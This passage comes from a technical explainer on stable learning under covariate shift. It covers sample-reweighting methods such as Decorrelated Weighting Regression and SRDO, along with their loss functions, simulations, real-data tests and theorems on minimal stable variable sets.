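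The main real-world test used data from a handbag advertising campaign on WeChat, a Chinese messaging app, with 14,891 "likes" and 93,108 "dislikes". The inputs described each user's age, friends, device and settings, converted to binary features. The researchers trained on users in their twenties and tested on four age groups: twenties, thirties, forties, and fifty and over. The new algorithm was about as accurate as the other methods for users in their twenties and had the lowest error in the three older groups.

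Its errors nevertheless varied more between age groups than those of the rival methods, so it had a worse Stability_Error. The researchers attributed this to differences in how often each age group liked the advertisement. After they resampled the test data to give every group the overall rate of about 14%, their algorithm was also the most stable. This is weaker evidence than the first comparison, because an analyst can't adjust the outcomes of an unknown environment in this way. Selecting examples by outcome also changes the distribution of the outcome given the inputs, which the method assumes is constant.

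In some simulations, the researchers created environments by favoring examples in which the unstable features matched the outcome, which they acknowledge violates their own assumption about stable variables. The algorithm still beat logistic regression in these simulations, and it also did so in a second set that satisfied the assumption.

As the researchers gave the balancing loss more importance, both Average_Error and Stability_Error fell at first. Beyond a certain point, Stability_Error kept falling while Average_Error slowly rose. To choose how much importance to give the balancing loss, they built artificial validation environments by resampling the training data unevenly, then minimised Average_Error plus five times Stability_Error. The factor of five is a judgement about how much accuracy to give up for stability.

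### What a causal reading requires

*Causal Inference and Stable Learning*, a tutorial at ICML 2019, presented causal inference as a tool for both explanation and stable prediction. Cui and colleagues also credit it with guiding decisions and preventing algorithmic bias. These aims do not all require the same assumptions.

An analyst who reads every coefficient of a balanced regression as a causal effect must assume that no feature has an unmeasured confounder and that every feature overlaps with all the others. Even if both assumptions hold, treating each feature in turn as the treatment means that some of its supposed confounders may be its consequences. A study of one treatment can avoid this problem by balancing only variables that were settled before the treatment.

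Suppose exercise prevents heart disease only by lowering blood pressure, and a model has both as inputs. When exercise is the treatment, the weights also balance blood pressure, which removes the route by which exercise works, so exercise gets a coefficient of zero. That is correct for prediction, since exercise adds nothing once blood pressure is known. But a patient who took the coefficient as advice would wrongly conclude that exercise is useless.

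A model can also predict well when its coefficients are not causal effects. Cui and colleagues give the example of ice cream and sunglasses, which both sell well in summer. A shop with no weather data can use sunglasses sales to predict ice cream sales, and this will work in any town where the weather drives both in the same way. But weather is an unmeasured confounder, so the coefficient on sunglasses sales is not a causal effect, and giving away sunglasses would not sell more ice cream. Kuang and colleagues make this distinction formally. Their assumption about stable variables is enough for prediction, but to estimate causal effects they add the condition that unmeasured influences on the outcome are unrelated to the stable variables once the other inputs are known.

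The weaker assumption can also fail. If one town gives away sunglasses, the relation between the two products changes there, and no weighting of the original town's inputs can correct the prediction. A study of a treatment effect in a single population does not have to assume that anything carries over to another population.

The two kinds of weighting also produce different populations. Propensity weights make each treatment group resemble a real population, such as the company's 2,000 customers. The weights 1/P(x) make every combination of features equally common, so that dogs are in water half the time, a mix that may not exist anywhere. A misspecified model fitted to that artificial population may not be the best fit for any real one.

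## Learning weights that remove pairwise correlations

The balancing methods of 2017 and 2018 required binary features and a binary outcome. In 2020, Kuang and colleagues dropped both restrictions with Decorrelated Weighting Regression (DWR), which handles continuous features and fits a linear regression. DWR learns sample weights to bring the weighted covariance of every pair of features close to zero.

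### The covariance loss

Let there be n training examples and p features. Write x_ij for the value of feature j in example i, and w_i for that example's weight. The weighted covariance of features j and k is

C_jk(w) = (1/n) Σ_i w_i x_ij x_ik − [(1/n) Σ_i w_i x_ij] · [(1/n) Σ_i w_i x_ik]

and the loss adds up the squares over all pairs:

L(w) = Σ_j Σ_{k≠j} C_jk(w)²

The loss treats all features alike, because the analyst does not know which ones are stable.

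A small loss also limits collinearity. For p features with a weighted variance of 1, Shen and colleagues show that if every pairwise correlation is at most ξ in absolute value, the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix is at least 1 − (p − 1)ξ. With ten features and correlations of at most 0.05, this lower bound is 0.55. A modelling error of at most δ can then distort the slopes by at most 1.35δ with unlimited data, compared with a limit of 10δ for two inputs with a correlation of 0.99.

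### Weights that bring the loss to zero

Lemma 1 of the DWR paper says that for a fixed number of features, there are non-negative weights for which the loss tends to zero as n grows. One such set is

w_i = f̂₁(x_i1) · … · f̂_p(x_ip) / f̂(x_i1, …, x_ip)

The denominator estimates how common the example's combination of values is, and the numerator estimates how common it would be if the features were independent. Both use kernel density estimators, which are smoothed histograms. For the pictures of dogs and water, the formula gives the same weights as before, 0.625 for the common groups and 2.5 for the rare ones.

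If the densities are known exactly, these weights turn the joint distribution into the product of the features' marginal distributions, so every covariance is zero. In a finite sample, the weighted covariances approach zero as the sample grows, by the law of large numbers. Shen and colleagues give a short proof of this kind for similar weights. They assume that the ratio of densities stays between two positive constants, which rules out combinations of values that are vanishingly rare in training.

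DWR searches directly for weights that reduce the loss. It does not calculate the weights in Lemma 1 because that requires density estimates, which become unreliable with many features. The lemma shows only that good weights exist in large samples. *Stable Learning via Sparse Variable Independence* (Yu, Cui and colleagues, 2022) points out that the loss is hard to bring near zero unless there are far more examples than features.

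### Why the squared weights need a penalty

Many sets of weights have zero loss, and some are useless. Putting all the weight on one example makes every weighted covariance zero, because a single example has no variation. Setting all the weights to zero has the same effect. DWR therefore adds two penalties:

L(w) + (λ₃/n) Σ w_i² + λ₄ · [(1/n) Σ w_i − 1]²

The λ₃ term favours even weights and the λ₄ term keeps their average close to 1. Even weights make the regression more precise. In Shen and colleagues' analysis, the upper bound on the coefficient error due to random noise is proportional to √(mean squared weight / n), so a mean squared weight of 4 raises the bound as much as losing three quarters of the data.

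In their work on averaging sample weights, Yu and colleagues consider a stricter version of DWR that requires every weighted mean and every weighted covariance to be zero. With p features, this gives p equations for the means, p(p − 1)/2 for the covariances and one for the sum of the weights. Ten features give 56 equations, so if there are 2,000 examples and the equations have a solution, they have infinitely many, and almost 2,000 of the weights can still be chosen freely.

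All the equations in this stricter version are linear in the weights, so the average of two solutions is also a solution. This means exactly one solution has the smallest sum of squares, and a penalty on squared weights would select it.

DWR itself lets the weighted means vary, which makes uniqueness harder to establish. According to Theorem 1 of the DWR paper, the penalised loss has a unique minimum if λ₃n is much larger than p² + λ₄, and p² is much larger than both λ₃ and λ₄. The dog and water pictures suggest that this needs a further condition. Weights of 1.31 for pictures with both features, 0.19 for those with neither, and 2 for those with only one give zero covariance and a mean squared weight of 1.5, slightly below the 1.56 for weights of 0.625 and 2.5. Swapping the weights for "both" and "neither" gives a second set that is exactly as good. With presence coded as 1 and absence as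 −1, there is still a tie under small penalties of the kind the theorem allows.

### Fitting the weights and the regression together

The full algorithm chooses the weights w and the regression coefficients β together. It minimises the weighted squared error

Σ w_i · (y_i − x_i·β)²

subject to these conditions:

- L(w) < λ₂, which limits the remaining correlation
- Σ |β_j| < λ₁, which limits the size of the coefficients, as in the lasso
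- (1/n) Σ w_i² < λ₃, which limits how uneven the weights are
- [(1/n) Σ w_i − 1]² < λ₄, which keeps the average weight near 1
- w_i ≥ 0 for every example

The paper writes the λs as limits, but its experiments seem to use λ₂ as the strength of a penalty, because raising it to 10 reduced both the average error and the instability.

The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Set every weight to 1 and every coefficient to 0.
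2. Hold the coefficients fixed and update the weights by gradient descent, which moves them in the direction that reduces the objective fastest.
3. Hold the weights fixed and update the coefficients in the same way.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the objective stops falling or the algorithm reaches a maximum number of rounds.

Each round takes time of order n·p², because there are p(p − 1)/2 pairs of features and each covariance is a sum over n examples. With 2,000 examples, evaluating the loss once takes about 90,000 products for ten features and about 1.6 million for forty. Updating the coefficients takes less time, of order n·p.

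Joint fitting makes the weights depend on the outcomes as well as the inputs, as in causally regularised logistic regression. Lemma 1 and Theorem 1 do not cover such weights, since they concern weights chosen from the inputs alone. In Xu and colleagues' description, DWR avoids this dependence by first learning the weights from the inputs and then running a weighted regression.

### The bias-rate simulation

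Kuang and colleagues tested DWR in the same simulation that showed the errors of least squares and the penalised methods. In the main version, the five stable features are normally distributed and neighbouring ones are mildly correlated. The five unstable features are independent of them and of one another. The outcome is

Y = S₁/3 − 2S₂/3 + S₃ − S₄/3 + 2S₅/3 + S₁S₂S₃ + noise

and the analyst fits a linear regression that omits the product S₁S₂S₃.

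To create each environment, the researchers kept an example with probability

|r|^(−5D), where D = |f(S) − sign(r)·V|

Here f(S) is the outcome without noise, V is one of the unstable features, and r is the bias rate. With r = 1.7, an example is always kept if V equals f(S). The probability of keeping it falls to 27% if they differ by 0.5 and to 7% if they differ by 1. With r = 3, those probabilities are 6% and 0.4%, so V follows the outcome much more closely. A negative r favors examples with V close to −f(S), which reverses the correlation. Selection depends on the inputs but not on the noise, so the distribution of the outcome given the inputs stays the same, as covariate shift requires.

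The models were trained at a single positive bias rate and tested at rates between −3 and −1 and between 1 and 3. The table shows the results for 2,000 training examples and ten features. Its first error column gives the total absolute error in the coefficients of the unstable features.

| Training bias rate | Method | Error in unstable coefficients | Average_Error | Stability_Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
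| 1.5 | Least squares | 0.243 | 0.486 | 0.058 |
| 1.5 | DWR | 0.052 | 0.476 | 0.010 |
| 1.7 | Least squares | 0.332 | 0.514 | 0.090 |
| 1.7 | DWR | 0.077 | 0.473 | 0.012 |
| 2.0 | Least squares | 0.441 | 0.568 | 0.144 |
| 2.0 | DWR | 0.119 | 0.476 | 0.008 |

At a bias rate of 1.7, DWR reduced the error in the unstable coefficients by about three quarters. The total error in the stable features' coefficients fell less, from 0.887 to 0.581. DWR also reduced Stability_Error by 87%, but Average_Error by only 8%, partly because no linear model can reproduce the product term. Stronger selection in training made least squares worse but hardly affected DWR's average error.

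Ordinary least squares predicted better than DWR when the test environment resembled the training one. For models trained at a rate of 1.7, least squares did better at test rates above 1.3, where V was still a useful substitute for the missing product. DWR did much better below −1.3, where the correlation had reversed. Average_Error therefore depends on the mix of test environments, which here covered equally wide ranges of negative and positive rates.

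DWR's advantage was smaller with forty features. In later tests with strongly correlated stable features, its average error was sometimes higher than that of least squares.

### Air pollution in ten states

The researchers also predicted PM10, the concentration of airborne particles up to 10 micrometres across, using data from the US Environmental Protection Agency. The inputs were temperature, humidity, air pressure, and wind speed and direction. They trained on one state, tested on ten states including that one, and used data from four of the ten to choose settings.

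Kuang and colleagues measured how far each state differed from the training state by adding up the absolute differences in the average of each input. DWR had a higher error than the other methods in states close to the training state and a lower one in more distant states. Its error also varied least across the ten states. They attribute the higher error in similar states to weighting, which added variance without any benefit because the original data already resembled the test data.

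The simulation showed the same pattern, but the explanation is less certain here. The distance compares only averages, so two states with the same average weather count as identical even if temperature and humidity are correlated in one and not in the other. PM10 also depends on local sources such as traffic and dust, which are not among the inputs. If those sources differ between states, the relation between weather and pollution may differ too, which would violate DWR's assumption that this relation is the same everywhere.

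### Where linear decorrelation fails

Once S and V are uncorrelated in the weighted data, the formula for V's coefficient in a regression with two centred inputs reduces to

β̂_V = E[V·g(S)] / E[V²]

where g(S) is the part of the true relation that the regression omits and the averages are weighted. The covariance loss contains no term for g(S), so it can be zero while this coefficient is large.

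This happens in the example with three values of S, where V is related to S² but not linearly to S. Equal weights already make the loss zero and have the smallest mean square of any weights that average 1, so they minimise the penalised loss. The weighted regression is then the same as the ordinary one, and V keeps its coefficient of 0.278. The joint version of DWR may shift some weight towards well-predicted examples, but it has no term that measures the link between V and S².

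DWR did better in the simulation because V followed f(S), which is mostly linear. V was therefore correlated with the stable features themselves as well as with the product term. In experiments, Kuang and colleagues found that removing V's correlation with the stable features also greatly reduced its correlation with the product term, but they did not prove this.

Xu and colleagues tested a harder case with 10,000 examples. When the omitted term was a product of three stable features, DWR still identified the stable features well. They then replaced the product with the output of a small neural network with random parameters. With strong selection in training, DWR failed to identify the stable features, while Shen and colleagues' method, which aims for full independence, did much better.

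### Adding higher moments

Kuang and colleagues suggest that an analyst can extend the loss to powers of the features. Instead of requiring only that each pair have zero covariance, the extended loss penalises departures from

E[X_j^a · X_k^b] = E[X_j^a] · E[X_k^b] for all positive whole numbers a and b

*When does E(X^k·Y^l)=E(X^k)·E(Y^l) imply independence?* (Bisgaard and Sasvári, 2006) shows that this condition implies two variables are independent if each variable's moments, the averages of its powers, fully determine its distribution. Features with a limited range meet this requirement. Some heavy-tailed distributions, such as the log-normal, do not, and Kuang and colleagues suggest grouping the values of such features into a finite number of categories.

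In the three-valued example, it is enough to add one term, the covariance of V with S², which is 0.267 in the training data. The following weights bring this covariance to zero and leave V uncorrelated with S.

| S | V | Share of cases in training | Weight | Weighted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 or 1 | +1 | 0.533 | 0.75 | 0.400 |
| −1 or 1 | −1 | 0.133 | 2 | 0.267 |
| 0 | +1 | 0.067 | 3 | 0.200 |
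| 0 | −1 | 0.267 | 0.5 | 0.133 |

After reweighting, V is +1 in 60% of cases whatever the value of S. The weighted regression gives V a coefficient of zero and recovers the earlier stable predictor, S + 2/3. The mean squared weight is 1.5, so the effective sample size is two thirds of the original.

Using powers up to K gives K² conditions for each pair of features and multiplies the time for each evaluation of the loss by the same factor. With powers up to three, ten features give 405 conditions instead of 45, and forty features give 7,020. If there are only 2,000 examples, those 7,020 conditions far outnumber the weights, and in general no set of weights can satisfy them all.

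Averages of higher powers are also harder to estimate, because a few extreme values dominate them. For two independent features with standard normal distributions, the product of their cubes has a standard deviation 15 times that of their plain product, so estimating its average with the same precision takes 225 times as many examples. In a small sample, the algorithm may therefore use very uneven weights to correct differences that are only noise.

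Even with every power included, the method compares only two features at a time, so cases like the two coin flips would still need terms for products of features. Ten features have 45 products of two and 120 products of three, and the term that Kuang and colleagues omitted in their simulation is one of those 120. An analyst who knew which product mattered could add it to the regression and would not need the weights.

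## Learning weights by estimating a density ratio

To extend DWR beyond linear correlation, an analyst has to choose which powers and products of the features to balance, and the list soon grows too long. The Sample Reweighted Decorrelation Operator (SRDO), which Shen and colleagues introduced in their paper on collinearity, avoids the need for a list by creating an artificial copy of the data in which the features are independent. It then trains a classifier to distinguish the copy from the original and computes the weights from the classifier's estimated probabilities.

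### From shuffled columns to weights

Picture the training inputs as a table with one row per example and one column per feature. SRDO then works as follows:

1. Build a second table of the same size, filling each cell with a random draw from the same column of the original. (Shuffling each column separately has almost the same effect.)
2. Label the shuffled rows Z = 1 and the original rows Z = 0, and train a classifier to estimate P(Z = 1 | x), the probability that a row with values x is a shuffled one.
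3. For each original row, calculate the odds P(Z = 1 | x) / P(Z = 0 | x).
4. Divide the odds by their average, so that the weights average 1.
5. Discard the shuffled rows and fit a weighted regression to the original ones.

Each feature keeps its own distribution in the shuffled table, but the features become independent because the values in a row come from different examples. A shuffled row might combine one house's floor area with another's number of bedrooms. An original row gets a large weight if its combination of values is more common in the shuffled table than in the original one.

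Bayes' rule shows why the odds are the right weights. Let p(x) be the density of the original rows and q(x) that of the shuffled rows, which is the product of the features' separate densities. Then

P(Z = 1 | x) = P(Z = 1) · q(x) / [P(Z = 1) · q(x) + P(Z = 0) · p(x)]

P(Z = 0 | x) = P(Z = 0) · p(x) / [P(Z = 1) · q(x) + P(Z = 0) · p(x)]

Dividing the first line by the second cancels the denominators:

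odds(x) = [P(Z = 1) / P(Z = 0)] · [q(x) / p(x)]

The first factor is 1 if the two tables have the same number of rows, and otherwise step 4 removes it. This leaves the density ratio q(x)/p(x), the weight that turns the training distribution into one with independent features.

The weights in Lemma 1 of the DWR paper have the same form, but calculating them requires estimating each density. *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation* (2023) warns that dividing one estimated density by another magnifies the errors in both. SRDO instead estimates the ratio directly.

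The method uses the outcomes only at step 5, so the weights depend on the inputs alone, unlike the weights in the joint version of DWR. An analyst can also use the same weights with the lasso or another standard method.

### Weights for the three-valued example

In the example with Y = S + S², V is +1 in 60% of the training cases, and S is −1 or 1 in two thirds of them. After shuffling, both are true in 0.6 × 2/3 = 40% of rows. The other shares are calculated the same way.

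| S | V | Share of original rows | Share of shuffled rows | Probability that a row is shuffled | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 or 1 | +1 | 0.533 | 0.400 | 0.429 | 0.75 |
| −1 or 1 | −1 | 0.133 | 0.267 | 0.667 | 2 |
| 0 | +1 | 0.067 | 0.200 | 0.750 | 3 |
| 0 | −1 | 0.267 | 0.133 | 0.333 | 0.5 |

The extended version of DWR used these same weights to balance V against S², but here the analyst does not need to know that S² matters.

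In the weighted data, V averages 0.2, S² averages 2/3, and their product averages 0.400 − 0.267 = 0.133. Since 0.2 × 2/3 is also 0.133, V and S² have zero covariance, and the regression again gives V a coefficient of zero.

Other weights would also make S and V independent. To prove that suitable weights exist, Shen and colleagues use a target distribution in which every combination of values is equally likely. In this example, that target gives weights of 0.625 and 2.5, which are slightly less even than those in the table.

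Even a perfect classifier would label only 63% of the rows correctly in this example, because every combination occurs in both tables. A low score is not a problem, since SRDO needs accurate probabilities, and a score near 50% would mean that the features were already almost independent.

### Which classifier can find the dependence

A logistic regression on the plain features will not work as the classifier, because it can use only differences between the two tables' feature averages, and shuffling leaves those averages unchanged. Apart from sampling noise, it would give every row a probability of 0.5 and a weight of 1.

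The classifier has to represent combinations of features. In the three-valued example, adding S² and V·S² to its inputs is enough to reproduce the table exactly. In the example with two coin flips, where V depends on both coins together but on neither alone, the classifier needs the product of all three features. If the features are jointly normal, the logarithm of the density ratio is quadratic in the features, so squares and products of pairs are enough.

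A neural network or a collection of decision trees can find such combinations without being given a list of them, but it may memorise individual rows. It would then assign every original row a probability close to 1 of being original, and after rescaling, the weights would mostly reflect accidental differences between tiny odds of not being original. An analyst can reduce this risk by calculating each row's odds with a classifier trained on other rows.

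Weights from a classifier cannot add feature combinations that the training data lack. The shuffled table may contain a tiny house with eight bedrooms, but if the original data have no such house, there is no row to weight.

### Fitting the ratio by least squares

Least-squares importance fitting (LSIF) estimates the density ratio without a classifier. *A Least-squares Approach to Direct Importance Estimation* (Kanamori, Hido and Sugiyama, 2009) developed it for ordinary importance weighting, where the second table holds real test inputs instead of shuffled rows.

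Write w(x) for the true ratio q(x)/p(x) and r(x) for a candidate. LSIF looks for the candidate with the smallest mean squared error over the original rows. Half of that error is

½ E_p[(r − w)²] = ½ E_p[r²] − E_p[r·w] + ½ E_p[w²]

where E_p is an average over the original distribution. The last term does not involve r, so the search can ignore it. The middle term contains the unknown w, but multiplying p(x) by w(x) gives q(x), so E_p[r·w] equals E_q[r], the average of r over the shuffled distribution. The quantity to minimise is therefore

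½ E_p[r²] − E_q[r]

An analyst can estimate both terms from the two tables without knowing w. In the three-valued example, suppose r can take a separate value for each of the four kinds of row. For S = 0 and V = +1, the analyst minimises ½(0.067)r² − 0.200r, which gives r = 0.200/0.067 = 3, the same weight as before.

In general, r is a weighted sum of functions that the analyst chooses in advance. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) describes two versions. The original requires r to be non-negative. The faster version, unconstrained LSIF, drops that requirement and penalises the squared coefficients, so the analyst only has to solve a set of linear equations. Some estimated weights may then be negative, and the analyst has to set them to zero. The paper's own method instead represents the ratio with a neural network and limits the ratio's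 mean square.

Xu and colleagues recommend LSIF for stable learning because it minimises the mean squared error of the weights, and their error bound for the regression coefficients requires that error to be small. A candidate's LSIF loss exceeds the lowest possible value by exactly half the mean squared error of its weights.

### Adapting the weights to logistic regression

For yes-or-no outcomes, the final model is usually a logistic regression, which gives some examples more influence than others even when their sample weights are equal. Let p̃(x) be an initial model's predicted probability of "yes". Near that model, the logistic loss is approximately a squared error in which each example has a built-in weight of p̃(x)·(1 − p̃(x)). This weight is 0.25 for a prediction of 0.5 and about 0.01 for a prediction of 0.99.

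Independence should therefore hold under the sample weights multiplied by these built-in weights. Shen and colleagues achieve this by setting

w(x) = odds(x) / [p̃(x) · (1 − p̃(x))]

If their odds are the same, an example with a prediction of 0.99 gets about 25 times the sample weight of one with a prediction of 0.5. Such uneven weights make the estimates less precise, so the researchers suggest ignoring examples that the initial model predicts accurately and confidently.

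It is safer to choose which predictions to drop by confidence alone, because dropping only the confident predictions that were right would change the distribution of the outcome given the inputs.

### Simulated data with correlated pairs

Shen and colleagues tested SRDO in their simulation with ten normally distributed inputs in five correlated pairs. They trained each method at one correlation and tested it at several others. The table shows the results for 1,000 training examples. The last column gives the average root mean squared error (RMSE) over the test environments, with its standard deviation in brackets.

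| Correlation in training | Method | Total coefficient error | Average RMSE (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Least squares | 1.528 | 1.173 (0.047) |
| 0.5 | SRDO | 1.402 | 1.141 (0.027) |
| 0.7 | Least squares | 1.896 | 1.261 (0.101) |
| 0.7 | SRDO | 1.759 | 1.130 (0.023) |
| 0.9 | Least squares | 2.964 | 1.476 (0.213) |
| 0.9 | SRDO | 2.544 | 1.225 (0.065) |

The noise in the outcome has a standard deviation of 1, so even a perfect predictor would have an RMSE of about 1. At a correlation of 0.9, SRDO roughly halved the excess over that level, from 0.476 to 0.225, and reduced the variation between environments by more than two thirds, but it reduced the coefficient error by only 14%.

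In another test, the researchers trained at a correlation of 0.8 and varied the test correlation from −0.9 to 0.9. All methods had similar errors when the test correlation was strongly positive, as in training. As the test correlation moved away from 0.8, SRDO's errors stayed more stable, while the other methods' errors rose quickly.

The prediction results may flatter SRDO somewhat. The researchers repeated the training 30 times and seem to have used the most accurate set of coefficients for prediction, which is possible only when the true coefficients are known. Picking the best of many fits helps most when the fits vary widely, and weighting tends to increase that variation. (For normal inputs with a correlation of 0.5 or more, the ideal weights have an infinite mean square.)

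### A modelling error that is linear

The printed formula for the simulated modelling error is b(X) = Xv, where v is the direction in which the inputs vary least. This formula raises a larger problem because it is linear in the inputs. With unlimited data, a linear regression returns the coefficients β + v for any weights that depend only on the inputs, so SRDO and least squares would make the same predictions in every environment.

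The reported results do not fit this formula. If v has length 1 and is equally likely to point in any of the directions of least variation, the total coefficient error should average about 2.65 at all three correlations, apart from a little noise. But the reported error for least squares almost doubles, from 1.53 to 2.96. With 10,000 examples and a correlation of 0.9, SRDO had a lower coefficient error than least squares, 2.76 against 3.17, although the two errors should have been nearly equal.

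A nonlinear modelling error would explain the pattern better. The bound δ/γ on the slope error grows by a factor of 2.2 as the correlation rises from 0.5 to 0.9, close to the reported factor of 1.9. The experiments may therefore have used a different error term from the printed one. The published version links to code on GitHub, and anyone relying on these results should check which term the code uses.

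The simulation supports the claim that SRDO reduces the bias from misspecification if the term was nonlinear. With a linear term, the simulation would contain no such bias, and any advantage would have to come from the finite samples or the way the researchers selected the fits. The later simulation by Xu and colleagues is a clearer test because its omitted terms are definitely nonlinear.

### House prices and advertisements

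The first test on real data used houses sold in King County, the area around Seattle, between May 2014 and May 2015. The 16 inputs included floor area, number of bedrooms and bathrooms, and year of construction. Shen and colleagues trained every method on houses built from 1900 to 1919, then tested it on six construction periods up to 2015. All the sales took place within about a year, so the periods differ in the kinds of houses sold but little in the general level of prices.

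SRDO had the lowest average error, and its error varied less between periods than that of the other methods. It was about as accurate as the others for houses built before 1940 and much more accurate for later ones. Every method's error grew as the houses became newer.

The year of construction may explain part of the result, along with correlation among the inputs, because it both defines the environments and serves as an input. A model trained on houses built up to 1919 must extrapolate by up to 96 years, and no weighting of the old houses can show how newer ones differ. A method that happens to give the year a smaller coefficient could do better on newer houses even if it handles the other correlations badly. Repeating the test without the year as an input would separate the two explanations.

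The second test used WeChat data from September 2015, with 56 features per user and "like" or "dislike" as the outcome. The researchers trained on users in their twenties and tested on five age groups, the oldest being 60 and over. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen "like" above a randomly chosen "dislike". Unlike the error measure in Kuang and colleagues' WeChat test, AUC does not change merely because one age group likes more advertisements than another.

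SRDO generally helped more in age groups that differed more from the training group, but the overall improvement was moderate. Shen and colleagues suggest that the inputs were less collinear than in the housing data, which left less bias to remove. Age was among the inputs, so this test also required extrapolation.

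## When independent inputs guarantee that unstable variables drop out

Xu and colleagues treat reweighting as a way to choose variables. The analyst reweights the samples to make the inputs independent, fits a weighted linear regression, and keeps only the inputs with non-zero coefficients. Their 2022 paper defines the set of inputs an analyst should keep, then proves that under ideal conditions every other input gets a coefficient of zero.

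### The smallest set that predicts the average

Let X be the full list of inputs. A stable variable set is any group S of them that satisfies

E[Y | S] = E[Y | X]

in the training distribution. It is a minimal stable variable set if no smaller group within it also satisfies the equation. In the example with Y = S + S², the average outcome depends only on S, so {S} and {S, V} are both stable variable sets and {S} is the minimal one.

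At least one minimal set always exists, because the full list of inputs satisfies the equation and an analyst could remove inputs until no more can be removed without violating it. If every input affects the average outcome, the minimal set is the full list and there are no unstable variables to remove. The definition doesn't require inputs to cause the outcome, so a symptom that helps to predict a disease belongs to the set even though the disease causes the symptom.

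The minimal set is unique if every combination of input values has a positive density. Suppose {A, B} and {A, C} each predict the average outcome as well as all the inputs do. Then the average outcome at A = a and B = b must equal the average at A = a and C = c. Since every b can occur with every c, the average cannot depend on B or C, and A alone is enough. The same reasoning shows that the overlap of any two stable variable sets is also a stable variable set, so only one set can be minimal.

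This argument fails for temperature in Celsius and temperature in Fahrenheit, because most combinations of the two never occur. Each predicts the outcome equally well, so there are two minimal sets. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) shows that when two features determine each other, common measures of importance rate both as unimportant, however strongly the outcome depends on them. This is because these measures score a feature only by what it adds to the others.

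Xu and colleagues then prove that the minimal set is the smallest one that allows the best possible predictions under covariate shift. They assume that the test environment has the same possible input combinations as the training data, that the analyst minimises squared error or logistic loss, and that the model can fit any function. Under covariate shift, the average outcome given all the inputs is the same in the training and test environments. A model with only S as input can reproduce that average everywhere in the test environment if the average is a function of S, but not if it also varies with some other input.

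Any set that contains the minimal one is equally good by this standard, including the full list of inputs. With unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model, using V would do no harm. The smallest set is preferable because real data and models are limited, and the model can then use V in place of something it has failed to learn.

### Inputs that change only the spread

The minimal stable variable set resembles an older concept, the Markov boundary, which is the smallest set of inputs that, once known, makes the outcome independent of all the other inputs. The Markov boundary therefore determines the outcome's whole distribution, not just its average.

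Suppose Y = X₁ + noise. When X₂ is 0, the noise is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and when X₂ is 1, it is +3 or −3 with equal probability. The average of Y given X₁ is X₁ in both cases, so the minimal stable variable set is {X₁}. The Markov boundary is {X₁, X₂}, because X₂ changes how far Y falls from that average. Knowing X₂ does not reduce the mean squared error, but an analyst who wants the narrowest range certain to contain Y needs it, since that range is X₁ ± 1 when X₂ is 0 and X₁ ± 3 when X₂ is 1.

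Inputs that determine the outcome's whole distribution also determine its average, so the minimal stable variable set always lies inside the Markov boundary. *Ensemble Conditional Variance Estimator for Sufficient Dimension Reduction* (2021) describes a parallel result for reducing many inputs to a few linear combinations, where the combinations that matter for the average lie within those that matter for the distribution. When the outcome is either 0 or 1, the minimal stable variable set and the Markov boundary are the same, because the average is the probability of a 1, which fixes the whole distribution. Xu and colleagues nevertheless count binary classification among the tasks for which the Markov boundary can include unnecessary variables.

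The choice of loss matters too. Minimising absolute error estimates the median, and an input can affect the median without affecting the mean. The theory also does not cover outcomes with three or more unordered categories, which have no meaningful average.

Xu and colleagues argue that the minimal stable variable set is easier to find than the Markov boundary, because Shah and Peters showed in 2020 that conditional independence is very hard to test. That advantage is smaller than it appears, because ruling an input out of the minimal set also requires a test, in this case to establish that the input does not change the average outcome once the others are known. *The Projected Covariance Measure for assumption-lean variable significance testing* (2022) explains that for continuous data this property is also untestable without further restrictions. A test that raises false alarms at most 5%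 of the time will detect a real effect at most 5% of the time. The reweighting theorem below avoids this problem only because it assumes that the analyst already has the right weights.

### Why an unstable input gets a coefficient of zero

Suppose the weights make all the inputs mutually independent and give each a weighted mean of zero. According to Theorem 5.1, a weighted linear regression on unlimited data then gives a coefficient of exactly zero to every input outside the minimal stable variable set.

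To prove this, let X_i be an input outside the set, let X_rest be all the other inputs, and let E_w denote an average over the weighted data.

1. The weights depend only on the inputs, so weighting does not change the average outcome given the inputs.
2. Because X_i is outside the minimal set, that average is some function f(X_rest) that does not involve X_i.
3. For any other input X_j, independence gives E_w[X_i·X_j] = E_w[X_i]·E_w[X_j] = 0. The weighted covariance matrix is therefore diagonal, and least squares finds each coefficient separately: β_i = E_w[X_i·Y] / E_w[X_i²].
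4. By steps 1 and 2, E_w[X_i·Y] = E_w[X_i·f(X_rest)]. Independence splits this into E_w[X_i]·E_w[f(X_rest)], which is zero because X_i has mean zero.

Although the regression is linear, the function f can have any shape, as long as the weighted variances are finite. If the regression has an intercept, the inputs do not need to have mean zero, and the same proof works with covariances in place of average products.

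Step 4 requires X_i to be independent of all the other inputs taken together, which is why V kept its coefficient of −0.4 in the example with two coin flips.

However, the proof doesn't use independence among the stable inputs, so an analyst who knew that X_i was unstable could leave the other inputs correlated with each other. Fröhlich, Durst and Behr (2025), in *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting*, use this to make one feature at a time independent of the rest. Their weight for a feature is the probability of its value divided by the probability of that value given all the other features, much like a propensity weight. They want to measure how important each feature is, so they can use different weights for each one. The usual stable predictor needs a single set of weights that works for all the inputs.

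### When a stable input also gets zero

Variable selection must keep the stable inputs as well as drop the unstable ones, and Theorem 5.2 gives a weaker guarantee that the stable inputs are kept. For any input in the minimal set, some weights exist that make the inputs independent and give that input a non-zero coefficient, but other weights that make the inputs independent may give it a coefficient of zero.

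If Y = S² and S is symmetric around zero, the outcome depends entirely on S, but the covariance of S and Y is E[S³], which is zero because positive and negative values cancel. A linear regression therefore gives S a coefficient of zero, and the analyst would discard it. SRDO would not prevent this, because its weights leave the distribution of each input unchanged.

Suppose S is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability. Weights of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 for the three values make the distribution lopsided, and a regression with an intercept then gives S a coefficient of 0.2. Theorem 5.2 guarantees that weights like these exist, but DWR and SRDO do not search for them. An algorithm that learns its weights from the inputs alone cannot determine that S needs a lopsided distribution.

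The theorem also needs a correction. Xu and colleagues allow only weights that give every input a mean of zero, and their regression has no intercept. Let Y = S₁·S₂. For any weights that satisfy their definition,

E_w[S₁·Y] = E_w[S₁²]·E_w[S₂] = 0

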